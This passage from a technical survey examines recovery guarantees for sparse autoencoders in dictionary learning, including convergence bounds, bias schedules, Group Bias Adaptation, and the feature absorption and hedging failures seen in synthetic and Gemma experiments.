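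‖Wᵢ − ζgᵢ − Aᵢ‖² ≤ (1 − ζpλᵢ)‖Wᵢ − Aᵢ‖² + ζ‖v‖²/(pλᵢ).

The last term is of order k²/d², plus a small multiple of the current squared distance.

If atoms occur with different frequencies pᵢ, the step size must stay within the bound for the most frequent one. Nguyen and colleagues set it to the largest of the values 1/(pᵢλᵢ), but the inequality requires the smallest. With the largest value, a weight vector whose atom occurs three times as often as the rarest overshoots, and its error doubles at every step. The smallest value makes learning slow for rare atoms: if an atom is 100 times rarer than the most common one, its weight vector closes only about 1% of the remaining distance per step.

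Rescaling the updated vector to length 1 could move it away from the atom. The paper's lemma bounds the increase in distance at a factor of two, which is presumably why the theorem requires τ above ½. A tighter calculation shows that rescaling multiplies the distance by at most 1/cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the vector and the atom. At a distance of 0.12, that is an increase of at most about 0.2%, so slower rates would also work.

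**Staying near the dictionary.** The argument applies again only if the new weights satisfy the same conditions as the old ones. The inequality above ensures that each weight vector stays close to its atom. The weights must also satisfy ‖W − A‖ ≤ 2‖A‖ in the spectral norm, which limits how far the errors of different units can line up. Closeness alone does not imply this. With 8,192 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, 2‖A‖ is about 4.8. If every weight vector were 0.12 away from its atom in the same direction, ‖W − A‖ would be about 10.9, and the bound on the interference would fail.

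Arora and colleagues prove that their update preserves the second condition. Each step shrinks W − A by a fraction of order pζ and adds matrices whose norms are much smaller than that fraction of ‖A‖, so ‖W − A‖ stays below 2‖A‖. Their proof needs k well below √d, but Nguyen and colleagues cite it for k up to d/log d without adapting it. If all pairs of atoms occur equally often, bounding the added matrices directly works for k well below d, so the gap can be repaired in that case.

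### The contraction in numbers

In an example with 8,192 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions and 25 signed atoms per sample, the starting distance 1/log d is 0.12, using the natural logarithm. With τ = 0.6 and an added squared error of (k/d)² = 0.000037 per atom (the theorem doesn't specify the constant, which is set to 1 here), the inequality gives the following bounds.

| Step | Squared distance | Distance |
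|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0144 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.0058 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.0024 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.00043 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.00012 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.008 |

After about eight steps the added error dominates, and the distance levels off at √(0.000037/0.6) = 0.0079. The actual floor for random atoms, calculated from the interference formula, is about 2k/√(nd), or 0.0086. At the floor, each weight vector tilts slightly away from the atoms that overlap with its own.

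The rate in the table is pessimistic. Given the right supports and unlimited data, a step of h/p replaces Wᵢ by roughly (1 − h)Wᵢ + hAᵢ, apart from the interference, so a single averaging step with h = 1 lands almost on the atom Aᵢ.

The guarantees are weaker with finite data. Arora and colleagues prove that their method works with about nk fresh samples per step, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 205,000 here. However, the distance from the dictionary that it is guaranteed to reach rises to order √(k/d). With a constant of 1, that is 0.078, only a third below the starting distance. Nguyen and colleagues leave finite samples to future work.

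The floor also grows with k. At the largest k that the support theorem allows, d/log d, the distance k/d equals 1/log d, so the convergence theorem guarantees no improvement over the starting point.

### Removing the floor

The error floor comes from interference that a single encoder pass leaves in the codes. Arora and colleagues almost eliminate this floor by changing the encoder for each atom i they update, making all the other weight vectors perpendicular to Wᵢ. The remaining error then goes to zero as the weights approach the dictionary, and the method still needs only polynomially many samples.

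*NOODL* (Rambhatla, Li and Haupt, 2019) refines the codes instead. It starts with weights at the same distance from the true dictionary, of order 1/log d, and with the same thresholded estimate of the codes. It then improves each code over several rounds. Each round computes the reconstruction error, corrects the code by Wᵀ times that error, and applies the threshold again. Both the weights and the codes converge to the true values at a geometric rate. The method needs about nk² samples per step, up from about nk. Neither method trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which computes its codes in one pass with one set of weights.

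### Nonnegative codes are harder

The theorem for nonnegative codes gives an added error of order k³/n, summed over all atoms, but the bounds in the appendix do not support this. They give interference of order pk/√n per unit. Multiplying by the step size gives a squared error of order k²/n per atom, or k² in total. The published sum seems to omit the step size.

The corrected floor is a distance of order k/√n per atom, where k is the number of atoms per sample and n is the number of atoms in the dictionary. For k = 25 and n = 8,192, the floor is 0.28 if the constant is 1, which is more than twice the starting distance of 0.12. With the same k and constant, the floor would fall below 0.12 only if the dictionary had more than about 43,000 atoms.

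The larger figure is not just a loose bound. Suppose there are 4,096 perpendicular atoms in 4,096 dimensions, each sample contains 25 of them, and all coefficients equal 1. Suppose also that each weight vector starts at its atom, shifted by 0.01 towards one common direction, such as the average of all the atoms. This start satisfies the conditions, since each vector is 0.01 from its atom and ‖W − A‖ is 0.64, below the limit of 2.

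The 25 active units now all err in the same direction, and their errors add up to 0.25. Each unit's gradient contains this combined error, so a step of 1/p moves each weight vector back by 0.25 instead of 0.01 and leaves it tilted by 0.24 to the other side. The total squared error rises from 0.4 to about 236, compared with the stated k³/n of 3.8, and the next step overshoots again.

In general, each step multiplies the shared tilt by about 1 − k, so for large k no step size of order n/k is safe. A step k times smaller prevents the overshoot, but each weight vector then covers only about 1/k of its remaining distance per step. Signed codes do not have this problem, because their random signs cancel the errors on average.

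For nonnegative codes, Nguyen and colleagues do not prove that the spectral condition still holds after a step. They propose projecting the weights back into a set where it holds, which ordinary training does not do. Their definition of this set depends on the true dictionary. In this example, projection would limit the shared tilt to about 0.03, but every step would still overshoot.

### Lowering the ReLU bias

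With ReLU, the proof must also handle the shrinkage that a bias causes. In the Gaussian mixture, the average gradient with a bias b is

gᵢ = p[(λᵢ + b)²Wᵢ − λᵢAᵢ].

To apply the correlation argument, Nguyen and colleagues require |(λᵢ + b)² − λᵢ| ≤ 2(1 − λᵢ). They start the bias at −1/log d and multiply it by √(1 − τ) at each step, the same factor by which the distance shrinks. They intend the bias to stay strong enough to keep stray units inactive as it shrinks toward zero.

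The two requirements conflict. At a distance of 0.1, support recovery needs a bias of about −0.1. Then λᵢ is 0.995, and the left side is 0.19 while the right side is 0.01. The proof wrongly treats the bias as negligible at this point.

A simpler argument still gives the conclusion. The problematic term points along Wᵢ, so it changes only the vector's length, and rescaling undoes that. A full step with a fixed bias of −0.4 gives about Aᵢ + 0.64Wᵢ, which reduces the tilt away from the atom to 0.64/1.64, or about 39%, of its previous value. So for one-atom samples, the method also converges with a constant bias, provided the bias keeps the other units inactive.

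If the bias keeps shrinking, it eventually falls below the largest positive inner product between two atoms, and a unit then fires on samples that contain only an overlapping atom. The schedule should therefore stop at about μ for a Gaussian mixture, and at a larger value when samples contain several atoms. The hard threshold avoids this problem because its cut-off stays at ½ throughout.

### What the guarantee assumes

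The starting condition is the most restrictive. At d = 4,096, the allowed distance of 1/log d is 0.12, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.993. A random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with a given atom. Experimenters usually count an atom as found at 0.95, so by that standard the theorem applies only after recovery is complete, and it shows that gradient descent then refines the match without losing it. This is true for every d above about 24, because 1/log d is then below 0.32, the distance that corresponds to a cosine of 0.95.

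The network must have exactly one unit per atom, M = n, so the size of the dictionary must be known. The theorem does not cover a spare unit that starts near an atom another unit already represents. Both units would fire for that atom, and the output would contain it twice.

The step size depends on how often atoms occur, so someone must also know k, besides the coefficient bounds that set the cut-offs.

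### Finding a warm start

For signed codes, Arora and colleagues supply the starting point with a separate algorithm. It draws two samples u and v and computes the matrix

M = average of ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ yyᵀ

over many fresh samples y. The weight ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ tends to be large when y contains an atom that u and v share. If they share exactly one atom, the top singular vector of M points close to it, and the second singular value is much smaller than the first. The algorithm checks for this gap, keeps the vector if it is not already on the list, and repeats until it has n vectors. With 8,192 atoms and 25 per sample, about 7% of random pairs share exactly one.

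The algorithm does not need to know n in advance if it continues until no new vectors appear. It needs about n samples for the pairs and nk for the averages, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its coherence condition is much stricter, with μ at most a small multiple of 1/(k log³ d). If μ = 1/√d and that multiple is 1, d must be above about 24 million for the condition to hold even with one atom per sample.

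Nguyen and colleagues say that this algorithm applies directly to autoencoders on signed codes. They conjecture that a version of it works for nonnegative codes, but they do not prove it.

### Random starts in the experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested their procedure on the easiest of the three models, a Gaussian mixture with 10 random centres in 784 dimensions. They generated 10,000 samples and trained a network with 10 ReLU units for 50 steps. The bias started at −1.25 and halved at every step. They compared three starting points: the true centres plus random noise of half their length, the top 10 principal components of the data, and random vectors.

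The reconstruction loss fell in all three cases, and reached low levels even from a random start when the noise in the data was small. But only training that started near the true centres recovered them. The distance was measured after matching units to centres as favourably as possible, so the failures do not come from a different ordering of the units.

Units that each respond to two centres, like the mixed unit in Tang and colleagues' example, could produce this lower loss without recovery.

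The runs only partly test the theory. After ten steps the bias is about −0.001, while the inner product of two random unit-length centres is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. So for most of the run, the bias no longer switches off units that overlap with the sample's centre. The resulting errors are small because there are so few centres in so many dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues did not test signed or nonnegative codes with several atoms per sample, where interference matters most.

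Sparse coding methods often work from random starts, and Arora and colleagues listed the reason as an open question. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues still called the validity of random initialization for autoencoders an open problem. Plascencia's networks also started from random weights, and none of them recovered the dictionary.

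## Setting the bias and counting the hidden units

Chen and colleagues prove recovery from a random start for Gaussian atoms. Their weight vectors keep length 1, and every unit has the same fixed negative bias and trains as though the other units were absent. Under conditions on the bias, the number of units and the balance between atoms, every atom gets a unit whose cosine similarity to it tends to 1 as n grows. The conditions are asymptotic, but substituting n = 65,536 shows roughly what they require.

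### From a bias to a frequency

Chen and colleagues scale the data so that every code has length 1 and every atom has length about √d. A random weight vector of length 1 then receives inputs that roughly follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and this stays true over the few steps that their training takes. A unit with bias −β therefore fires on a fraction p of the samples, where p is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds β, or roughly exp(−β²/2). Choosing the bias amounts to choosing this fraction, the target activation frequency. The theorem allows

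1/n ≪ p ≪ min{d/n, n^(−(1+h⋆²)/2)},

where h⋆ measures how strong the coefficients are and equals 1/√k if they are all equal.

The lower limit comes from how often atoms occur. Each atom appears in a fraction k/n of the samples, with k treated as a constant, and the proof requires units that fire at least about that often.

The limit d/n comes from the speed of learning. Samples that contain atom i push the weight vector towards Aᵢ, and the push is stronger when the two are better aligned. All the other samples on which the unit fires keep the weight vector pointing in its current direction, because the unit fires only on samples that overlap with its weights. Each step therefore multiplies the cosine with the atom by about d/(np), ignoring constants and logarithms. Starting from a cosine of order 1/√d, the unit reaches its atom in a constant number of steps only if p is well below d/n.

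The last limit comes from stray pushes towards other atoms. Suppose every coefficient equals h. Two samples that share atom j, and no other atom, have inputs with correlation h², so both exceed the threshold with probability about

exp(−β²/(1 + h²)) = p^(2/(1+h²)).

Summed over all n atoms, the stray push has a squared length about n·p^(2/(1+h²)) times that of the push towards the unit's own atom, so it is negligible when p is well below n^(−(1+h²)/2).

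The two upper limits cross at d = n^((1−h⋆²)/2), which is 40 dimensions for n = 65,536 and k = 3. With fewer dimensions, in what Chen and colleagues call the high superposition regime, the allowed frequency grows in proportion to d. With more dimensions, in the low superposition regime, the limit does not depend on d. The paper puts the boundary at roughly d = √n, which is its value when h⋆ is close to zero. By that rule, a language model with 4,096 dimensions enters the high superposition regime only if it stores more than about 17 million atoms.

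These powers of n omit logarithmic factors that are not small. For k = 3, the condition on the bias allows β between 3.85 and 4.71. The approximation exp(−β²/2) gives frequencies from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, but the exact Gaussian probabilities are about ten times lower, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵.

### When no bias works

The full theorem has one more condition, which the formula above omits:

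β² > 4(1 + ε)² h⋆² log n, for a small constant ε.

The threshold β must be high enough that a single atom cannot activate the wrong unit. The proof tracks n chosen units and their inner products with n atoms, and the largest of these n² Gaussian inner products is about 2√(log n). An atom with coefficient h⋆ can therefore add up to about 2h⋆√(log n) to the wrong unit's input, and β must exceed this. Since p cannot be below 1/n, β² is also at most 2 log n. Both bounds on β can hold only if h⋆² < 1/2.

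With equal coefficients, h⋆² = 1/k, so the theorem requires k ≥ 3, a restriction Chen and colleagues note in an appendix. The shorter formula would wrongly allow k = 2.

The restriction comes from the proof, because data with k = 1 are easy. A unit that fires only on samples of one atom points exactly along that atom after one large step. With p = 1/n, a random unit responds only to a given atom with probability about 1/(en). With 40 units per atom, we expect to miss about 0.03 of 65,536 atoms.

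With unequal coefficients, h⋆ is harder to calculate. If two samples contain an atom with coefficients x and x′, their inputs have correlation xx′. Equation F.1 of the paper averages, over all such pairs, a bound on the chance that one sample fires the unit given that the other does. The single coefficient that would give the same average is a lower bound on h⋆, and three similar averages give further bounds. h⋆ is closer to an effective coefficient that gives most weight to the strongest occurrences than to the variance of the nonzero coefficients, which is how Chen and colleagues suggest thinking of it. Equal coefficients have zero variance, but h⋆ is then 1/√k, its lowest possible value.

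For example, suppose each sample contains one atom with coefficient 0.8 and four with coefficient 0.3, so the code has length 1. As n grows, the threshold rises and the strong occurrences dominate the averages, so h⋆ tends to 0.8. Then h⋆² is 0.64 and no bias satisfies the theorem, although one would if the five coefficients were equal. The theorem therefore excludes data in which one atom often makes up more than half of a sample's squared length.

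### Counting the hidden units

Before a unit can learn atom i, it has to fire on samples that contain the atom. A sample with coefficient h adds hg to the unit's input, where g = √d⟨Wᵢ, Aᵢ⟩ is a standard Gaussian number at the start. The proof allots M/n random units to each atom, and the largest g among them is about √(2 log(M/n)). Requiring h times this to exceed β gives

M ≥ n·exp(β²/(2h²)) ≈ n·(1/p)^(1/h²).

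Here h is the atom's cut-off level, the largest value that a non-negligible share of its occurrences reach. With equal coefficients, 1/h² = k.

The table applies these formulas to 65,536 atoms. The lowest allowed frequency is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in every row, and the last column uses the highest allowed frequency, which needs the fewest units.

| Atoms per sample, equal coefficients | Highest p | d/n is the tighter limit below | Hidden units |
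|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | – | – |
| 3 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | d = 40 | n³ = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | d = 84 | n⁴ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | d = 147 | n^6.5 = 2.0 × 10³¹ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | d = 205 | n¹⁴ = 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ |

Stronger coefficients reduce the bound, and Chen and colleagues point out that a strong atom needs exponentially fewer units. But when all atoms have the same coefficient distribution, the number of units cannot fall below about n³. This is because the condition that keeps a single atom from activating the wrong unit makes β²/2 at least 2h⋆² log n, and h⋆ is at least about as large as h, so exp(β²/(2h²)) is at least about n².

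For k = 3, Chen and colleagues simulated 65,536 atoms with about 262,000 units, or four per atom, which is a billion times fewer than the theorem requires. They attribute the gap to the assumption that units train independently. In the theorem, each unit's contribution to the output is scaled down almost to zero, so the reconstruction error is always the whole sample, and any number of units can converge on the same atom. In ordinary training, once a unit has learned an atom, the output contains it and the error no longer does, so training barely moves other units towards it.

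This only partly explains why ordinary training wastes fewer units on duplicates. With k = 3 and β = 3.85, a random unit starts above the threshold for a given atom with probability about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Among 262,000 units and 65,536 atoms, the expected number of unit-atom pairs that start above the threshold is 0.2. Even if no two units learned the same atom, it would take about 7 × 10¹⁰ units to give each atom one that starts above its threshold. So the units in the simulation must have found their atoms from starts below the threshold, which the proof does not cover. This may have been possible because the simulated bias starts at zero and falls during training, so at first each unit fires on about half of the samples. The simulations do not test this separately.

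### What the simulations show

The simulations use ReLU units, an output scale of 1 and a bias that adapts to a single target frequency. Each sample combines k random atoms with coefficients of 1/√k. The outcome is the share of atoms found, called the feature recovery rate.

Chen and colleagues varied the frequency p and the dimension d together for k = 3. With 128 atoms and 512 units, the theorem covers frequencies from 0.008 to 0.039, and they report that the successful runs agree with this range. With 65,536 atoms, recovery was high below a line in the plane of d and p, as the limit d/n predicts. Some runs with d above √n also succeeded at frequencies that the theorem does not cover. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem gives only sufficient conditions, and that the simulated algorithm differs slightly from the one in the proof.

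To test the width bound, they used 384 atoms in 100 dimensions, 10 million samples and p = 0.01, and varied k and M. The number of units needed for high recovery grew exponentially with k, which they take as a match with the theory. But the growth rate cannot match. At p = 0.01 the bound multiplies M by 100 for each additional atom per sample, whereas the required width in their experiments could vary by at most a factor of three, because full recovery needs at least n units and they say they used at most 3n.

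In another test with 512 units and k = 7, half of the atoms kept a coefficient of 0.378 and the other half had coefficients spread around that value. The spread raised the cut-off level for the second half, and those atoms were recovered more reliably.

### Adjusting the bias during training

Chen and colleagues' practical algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, adjusts each unit's bias according to how often the unit fires, instead of calculating the bias from n, k and the coefficients. It divides the units into groups of equal size with different target frequencies. In the basic description, the first group has a target of 0.1 and each later group has half the target of the one before.

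1. Take a batch of samples, scale each to length 1, and compute the reconstruction loss.
2. Update the weights, the output scales and the common offset with an ordinary optimiser, but leave the biases alone.
3. For each unit, record the fraction p̂ of samples on which it fired and its largest input r, counting the bias. If the unit never fired, r is zero.
4. Every 50 steps, lower the bias by 0.01r for each unit with p̂ above its group's target, but never below −1.
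5. At the same time, raise the bias for each unit with p̂ below 10⁻⁶, but never above 0. The increase is 0.01 times the average r of the units in the group that did fire.

Then the record starts afresh. All biases start at zero.

Lowering the bias by the full r would stop the unit from activating, so each update closes 1% of the gap between the threshold and the largest input. Suppose a unit's weights stay fixed, its inputs are Gaussian, and the largest input is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. Then its activation frequency falls to 0.1 after about 36 updates and to 0.001 after about 132 updates (6,600 training steps).

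The target acts only as an upper limit on how often a unit fires. A unit that fires less often than its target keeps its bias, as long as it fires more than once in a million samples. In the language-model runs, the record held about 40,000 tokens, so a unit that fired once had a frequency above 10⁻⁶, and only units that never fired in the record had their biases raised. A record of that size is also too short for very low targets, because a unit firing at a target rate of p = 1/65,536 would fire 0.6 times in it on average.

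The floor of −1 handles atoms that occur more often than the highest target. Without it, the rule would keep lowering the bias of such an atom's unit until the unit stopped activating. Chen and colleagues also found that the floor prevents a runaway process in which a unit's weights grow to compensate for its falling bias, which then falls further.

The algorithm differs from the one in the theorem in several ways.

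| | Theorem | Group Bias Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | weights only | weights, output scales, common offset; biases by the rule above |
| Bias | one fixed value | starts at zero, separate for each unit |
| Target frequency | one | one per group |
| Influence of other units | none | through the reconstruction error |
| Activation | a smooth version of ReLU | ReLU or JumpReLU |
| Weight length | reset to 1 after each step | free |
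| Steps | a constant number, on all the data | many, on small batches |
| Atoms | Gaussian, with similar frequencies | unrestricted |

The theorem's units do not interact, so Chen and colleagues consider the extension to several groups straightforward. The proof does not cover the other differences. JumpReLU, which they use for language models, violates the theorem's smoothness condition.

### Matching units to atoms

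The groups are useful because a unit tends to learn atoms that occur about as often as it fires. Chen and colleagues derive this by replacing 1/n in the allowed range with the frequency f of a single atom, which gives

f < p < min{f^((1+h⋆²)/2), d·f}.

For k = 3 and large d, a unit that fires on 1% of samples can therefore learn atoms that occur in 0.1% to 1% of them. When the firing rate halves from one group of units to the next, the groups' ranges overlap heavily, so the rates need not be exact. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues call the match "neuron resonance" and base the algorithm's design on it. The formula allows p to be anywhere from f to roughly √f when h⋆ is small, although "resonance" suggests equal frequencies.

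The substitution is not a proof, because the theorem assumes that all atoms occur about equally often. When they do not, stray pushes from common atoms drown out a rare one. By the calculation above, the squared stray push relative to the push towards atom i becomes

p^(2/(1+h²)) · Σⱼ(fⱼ/fᵢ)².

If an atom is ten times rarer than the rest, its ratio is 100 times larger. For k = 3, this lowers the highest workable p by a factor of 21. With 65,536 atoms, the highest workable p is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, barely above the lower limit.

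Chen and colleagues also tested unequal frequencies, using the same 384 atoms, k = 3 and 1,024 units but making half of the atoms rarer than the others. With a single target of 0.01, recovery fell sharply once the rare atoms occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With four groups of units and targets from 0.005 to 0.05, the network still learned a good part of the rare atoms at a ratio below 0.1. The formula for the stray push predicts failure at ratios of about 0.5 for the single target and 0.27 for the group with the lowest target. It correctly predicts that the groups can handle rarer atoms, but both predicted limits are higher than the ratios at which recovery actually failed. The groups gave no clear advantage when atoms differed in strength instead of frequency.

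A firing frequency in the allowed range is good for learning atoms but may be too high for reading codes accurately. With k = 3 and 65,536 atoms, each atom is in 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the samples. A unit at the highest allowed frequency fires 13 times as often as its atom occurs, so at least 92% of its activations are false. The bias window for support recovery from a warm start is much stricter, so a trainer who wants accurate codes would have to lower the bias once the weights have converged. At d = 1,024 there is plenty of room to lower it, because a present atom gives its unit an input of about 18 and interference has a standard deviation of about 1.

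### What ℓ1 and TopK ask the trainer to guess

Other training methods also need a number that stands for something unknown about the data.

| Method | Setting | What the trainer has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | λ, the price of activation | how large coefficients are compared with reconstruction errors |
| TopK | K active units in every sample | how many atoms a sample contains |
| Bias adaptation with one target | p, the share of samples on which each unit fires | how often an atom occurs |
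| Group Bias Adaptation | highest and lowest targets, number of groups | the range of atom frequencies |

An ℓ1 penalty controls the activation frequency only indirectly, through its balance with the squared error. This balance shifts as the weights change, and it depends on the scale of the data. Doubling every sample quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same λ has half the relative effect. Chen and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1 on language models.

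TopK keeps K units active for every sample but does not restrict how often each unit fires, so units for common and rare atoms can coexist without groups. Bias adaptation instead limits how often each unit fires and lets the number of active units vary between samples.

Group Bias Adaptation replaces a single guess with a range of targets, which is easier to get right. Chen and colleagues describe the method as nearly tuning-free, but the choice of range still matters. Their default for language models has about 66,000 units in ten groups, with targets from 0.1 down to 0.001. Those targets act as ceilings that add up to about 1,600 active units per token, compared with 50 to 600 in their TopK networks.

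They also compared the two methods on 4,096 synthetic atoms in 128 dimensions, with k = 3 and 16,384 units. Both recovered nearly all the atoms, TopK at its better settings of K between 3 and 125. Chen and colleagues add that Group Bias Adaptation found the correct number of active units, three per sample, by itself. But its five target frequencies, which act as ceilings, were between 0.0001 and 0.001, close to the true frequency of 0.0007, and already limited the average to about seven active units.

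## What is learned when the data break the assumptions

The recovery theorems assume that atoms occur in nearly random combinations, with similar frequencies and strengths. They also assume that the network has enough units and a suitable limit on how many may fire. Concepts in text satisfy few of these assumptions. For example, "Paris" implies "city", and "noun" is far more common than either. Most experiments in this section use synthetic data, so we can compare what the units learned with the true atoms.

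### Atoms that occur together

Chen and colleagues' proof that the data determine the atoms requires a limit on how often any two atoms occur together. Among the samples that contain one atom, the share that also contain the other must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of atoms. They tested this condition with 256 atoms in 48 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units, so 1/√n was 1/16, or 6.25%. Recovery collapsed as the share approached that value. When each sample contains three atoms chosen at random, the share is 2/255, or 0.8%.

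A simple average shows why companions matter. A unit that fires on the samples containing atom i is pulled towards their mean. If all coefficients are equal and a share qⱼ of those samples also contains atom j, the mean points along

Aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ qⱼAⱼ.

If every sample has k atoms, the shares add up to k − 1. So if no share exceeds q, the sum of their squares is at most q(k − 1). For nearly perpendicular atoms with k = 3 and q = 1/16, the cosine between the mean and Aᵢ can fall to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for random supports.

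This calculation considers the unit in isolation. In ordinary training, the pull towards atom j disappears once another unit reproduces that atom, so co-occurrence is less harmful when every atom has its own unit. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that a network with one unit per atom and the right number of active units learned all 50 perpendicular atoms exactly when their correlations were chosen at random. Chen and colleagues' 256 atoms in 48 dimensions overlap heavily, which makes it harder for units to represent separate atoms.

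In the extreme case where two atoms always occur together in the same proportion, the samples contain only their weighted sum, so no method can recover the two directions from the data.

### When one atom implies another

Suppose atom 2 occurs only in samples that also contain atom 1, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S". The atoms are perpendicular and all coefficients equal 1. As an earlier section showed, an ℓ1 penalty then prefers a unit for A₁ + A₂ to a unit for A₂. To keep the reconstruction exact, the first unit must also stop firing when atom 2 is present. A network with separate encoder and decoder weights can arrange this:

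| | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors | Activations on A₁ | Activations on A₁ + A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | A₁ and A₂ | A₁ and A₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Absorbing pair | A₁ − A₂ and √2A₂ | A₁ and (A₁ + A₂)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 |

Both pairs reconstruct every sample perfectly, but the absorbing pair never uses more than one unit per sample. Its advantage is greater in a TopK network with K = 1, where the true pair loses one atom from every sample that contains both. In that case tied weights suffice, with W₁ = A₁ and W₂ = (A₁ + A₂)/√2, because the correct unit receives the largest input on every sample.

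Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption. They prove that training can slide into it gradually. Their proof uses encoder vectors A₁ − δA₂ and A₂, and decoder vectors A₁ and A₂ + δA₁, where δ runs from 0 (the true pair) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is exact for every δ. If both atoms occur together with probability p₁₁ and atom 1 occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average total activation is

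p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

which falls steadily as δ grows.

The second decoder vector in this proof gets longer as δ grows, which lets its unit use smaller activations, so part of the reduction in total activation could be an artefact of scale. If we hold the decoder vectors at length 1, the total on a sample with both atoms becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds.

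Chanin and colleagues trained a four-unit network on four perpendicular atoms in 50 dimensions. Atom 1 occurred in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the network recovered them. When atom 2 occurred only with atom 1, the network learned the absorbing pair and still recovered the two unrelated atoms. The ℓ1 coefficient was 3 × 10⁻⁵. By the formula with decoder vectors of length 1, the average total activation is 0.300 for the true pair and 0.271 for the absorbing pair, so absorption lowers the loss by less than 10⁻⁶. Because both pairs reconstruct the data equally well, even this small difference favors absorption, and weakening the penalty does not remove the preference.

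In real data the parent atom's strength varies, and a single unit for A₁ + A₂ cannot follow those variations. Chanin and colleagues repeated the run with a varying strength for atom 1 and found partial absorption:

| Strength of atom 1 | Strength of atom 2 | Activation of parent's unit | Activation of child's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
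| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child's unit that always contributes about 0.78 of atom 1, with the parent's unit supplying the rest. When the parent's strength is below 0.78, there is nothing left to supply, so the parent's unit is inactive.

Absorption does not require strict nesting either. In another run, atom 2 occurred without atom 1 in 5% of its samples, and the parent's unit still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever atom 2 was present. The penalty alone does not explain this result. When atom 2 occurred alone, the learned network wrongly added about 0.3 of atom 1. On average, that mistake adds several hundred times as much to the loss as absorption removes at a penalty of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Unless this run used a much stronger penalty, it had not reached the minimum of its loss.

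A test that compares decoder vectors with atoms can miss absorption. In the absorbing pair, the parent's decoder vector equals A₁ exactly, so the test counts atom 1 as found. But the parent's encoder vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with A₁, and the child's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.71 with A₂. A gap between a unit's encoder and decoder vectors is therefore a warning sign of absorption, although Chanin and colleagues note that it can have other causes.

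They looked for absorption in language models using a spelling task. They trained a linear classifier to detect a token's first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, and used its direction as a stand-in for the unknown atom. One sparse autoencoder from the public Gemma Scope collection had a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a unit for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" unit's cosine with the classifier direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the first unit's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" unit greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and this effect vanished once they removed the classifier direction from the unit.

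Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser networks. The measure counts a case only if one unit's effect on the answer clearly exceeds all the others', so it misses cases in which several units share the absorbed direction. It also requires a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier direction, but about one in nine random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would pass. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the effects of switching units off.

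Chanin and colleagues suggest several remedies, among them penalties that treat related units as a group, but did not test any.

### Too few units for the atoms

Absorption gets worse as the network gets wider, but narrow networks fail in a different way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a narrow network has no unit for an atom, training adds part of that atom to the units of the atoms it correlates with.

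Their simplest network has one hidden unit, separate encoder and decoder weights, and a constant offset added to the output. The data contain two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of 1. Suppose the unit fires with strength 1 exactly when atom 1 is present. The output is then one fixed vector when atom 1 is absent and another when it is present, and the squared error is lowest when each equals the mean of its samples. The offset becomes the mean without atom 1, and the unit's decoder vector becomes the difference between the two means:

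A₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)]A₂,

where P(2 | 1) is the probability of atom 2 when atom 1 is present. The unit therefore picks up atom 2 with the sign of the correlation. The formula agrees with all four of their cases:

| Relation between the atoms | P(2 given 1) | P(2 without 1) | Predicted share of A₂ | What the unit learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A₁ alone |
| Atom 2 only with atom 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | A₁ plus about a quarter of A₂ |
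| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | a positive share of A₂, at a weak penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative share of A₂ |

In the independent case, the learned offset is 0.2 times A₂, as the formula predicts. In the nested case, the learned share of A₂ is slightly above 0.2 because the unit also activates more strongly when atom 2 is present. According to the formula, mixing lowers the average squared error in the nested case from 0.05 to 0.04.

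A stronger ℓ1 penalty helps only when the correlation is positive and atom 2 sometimes occurs alone. The mixed unit then also fires on samples without atom 1, and the penalty discourages these extra activations. With a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the unit learned only A₁. In the nested and negatively correlated cases, mixing causes no extra activations, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

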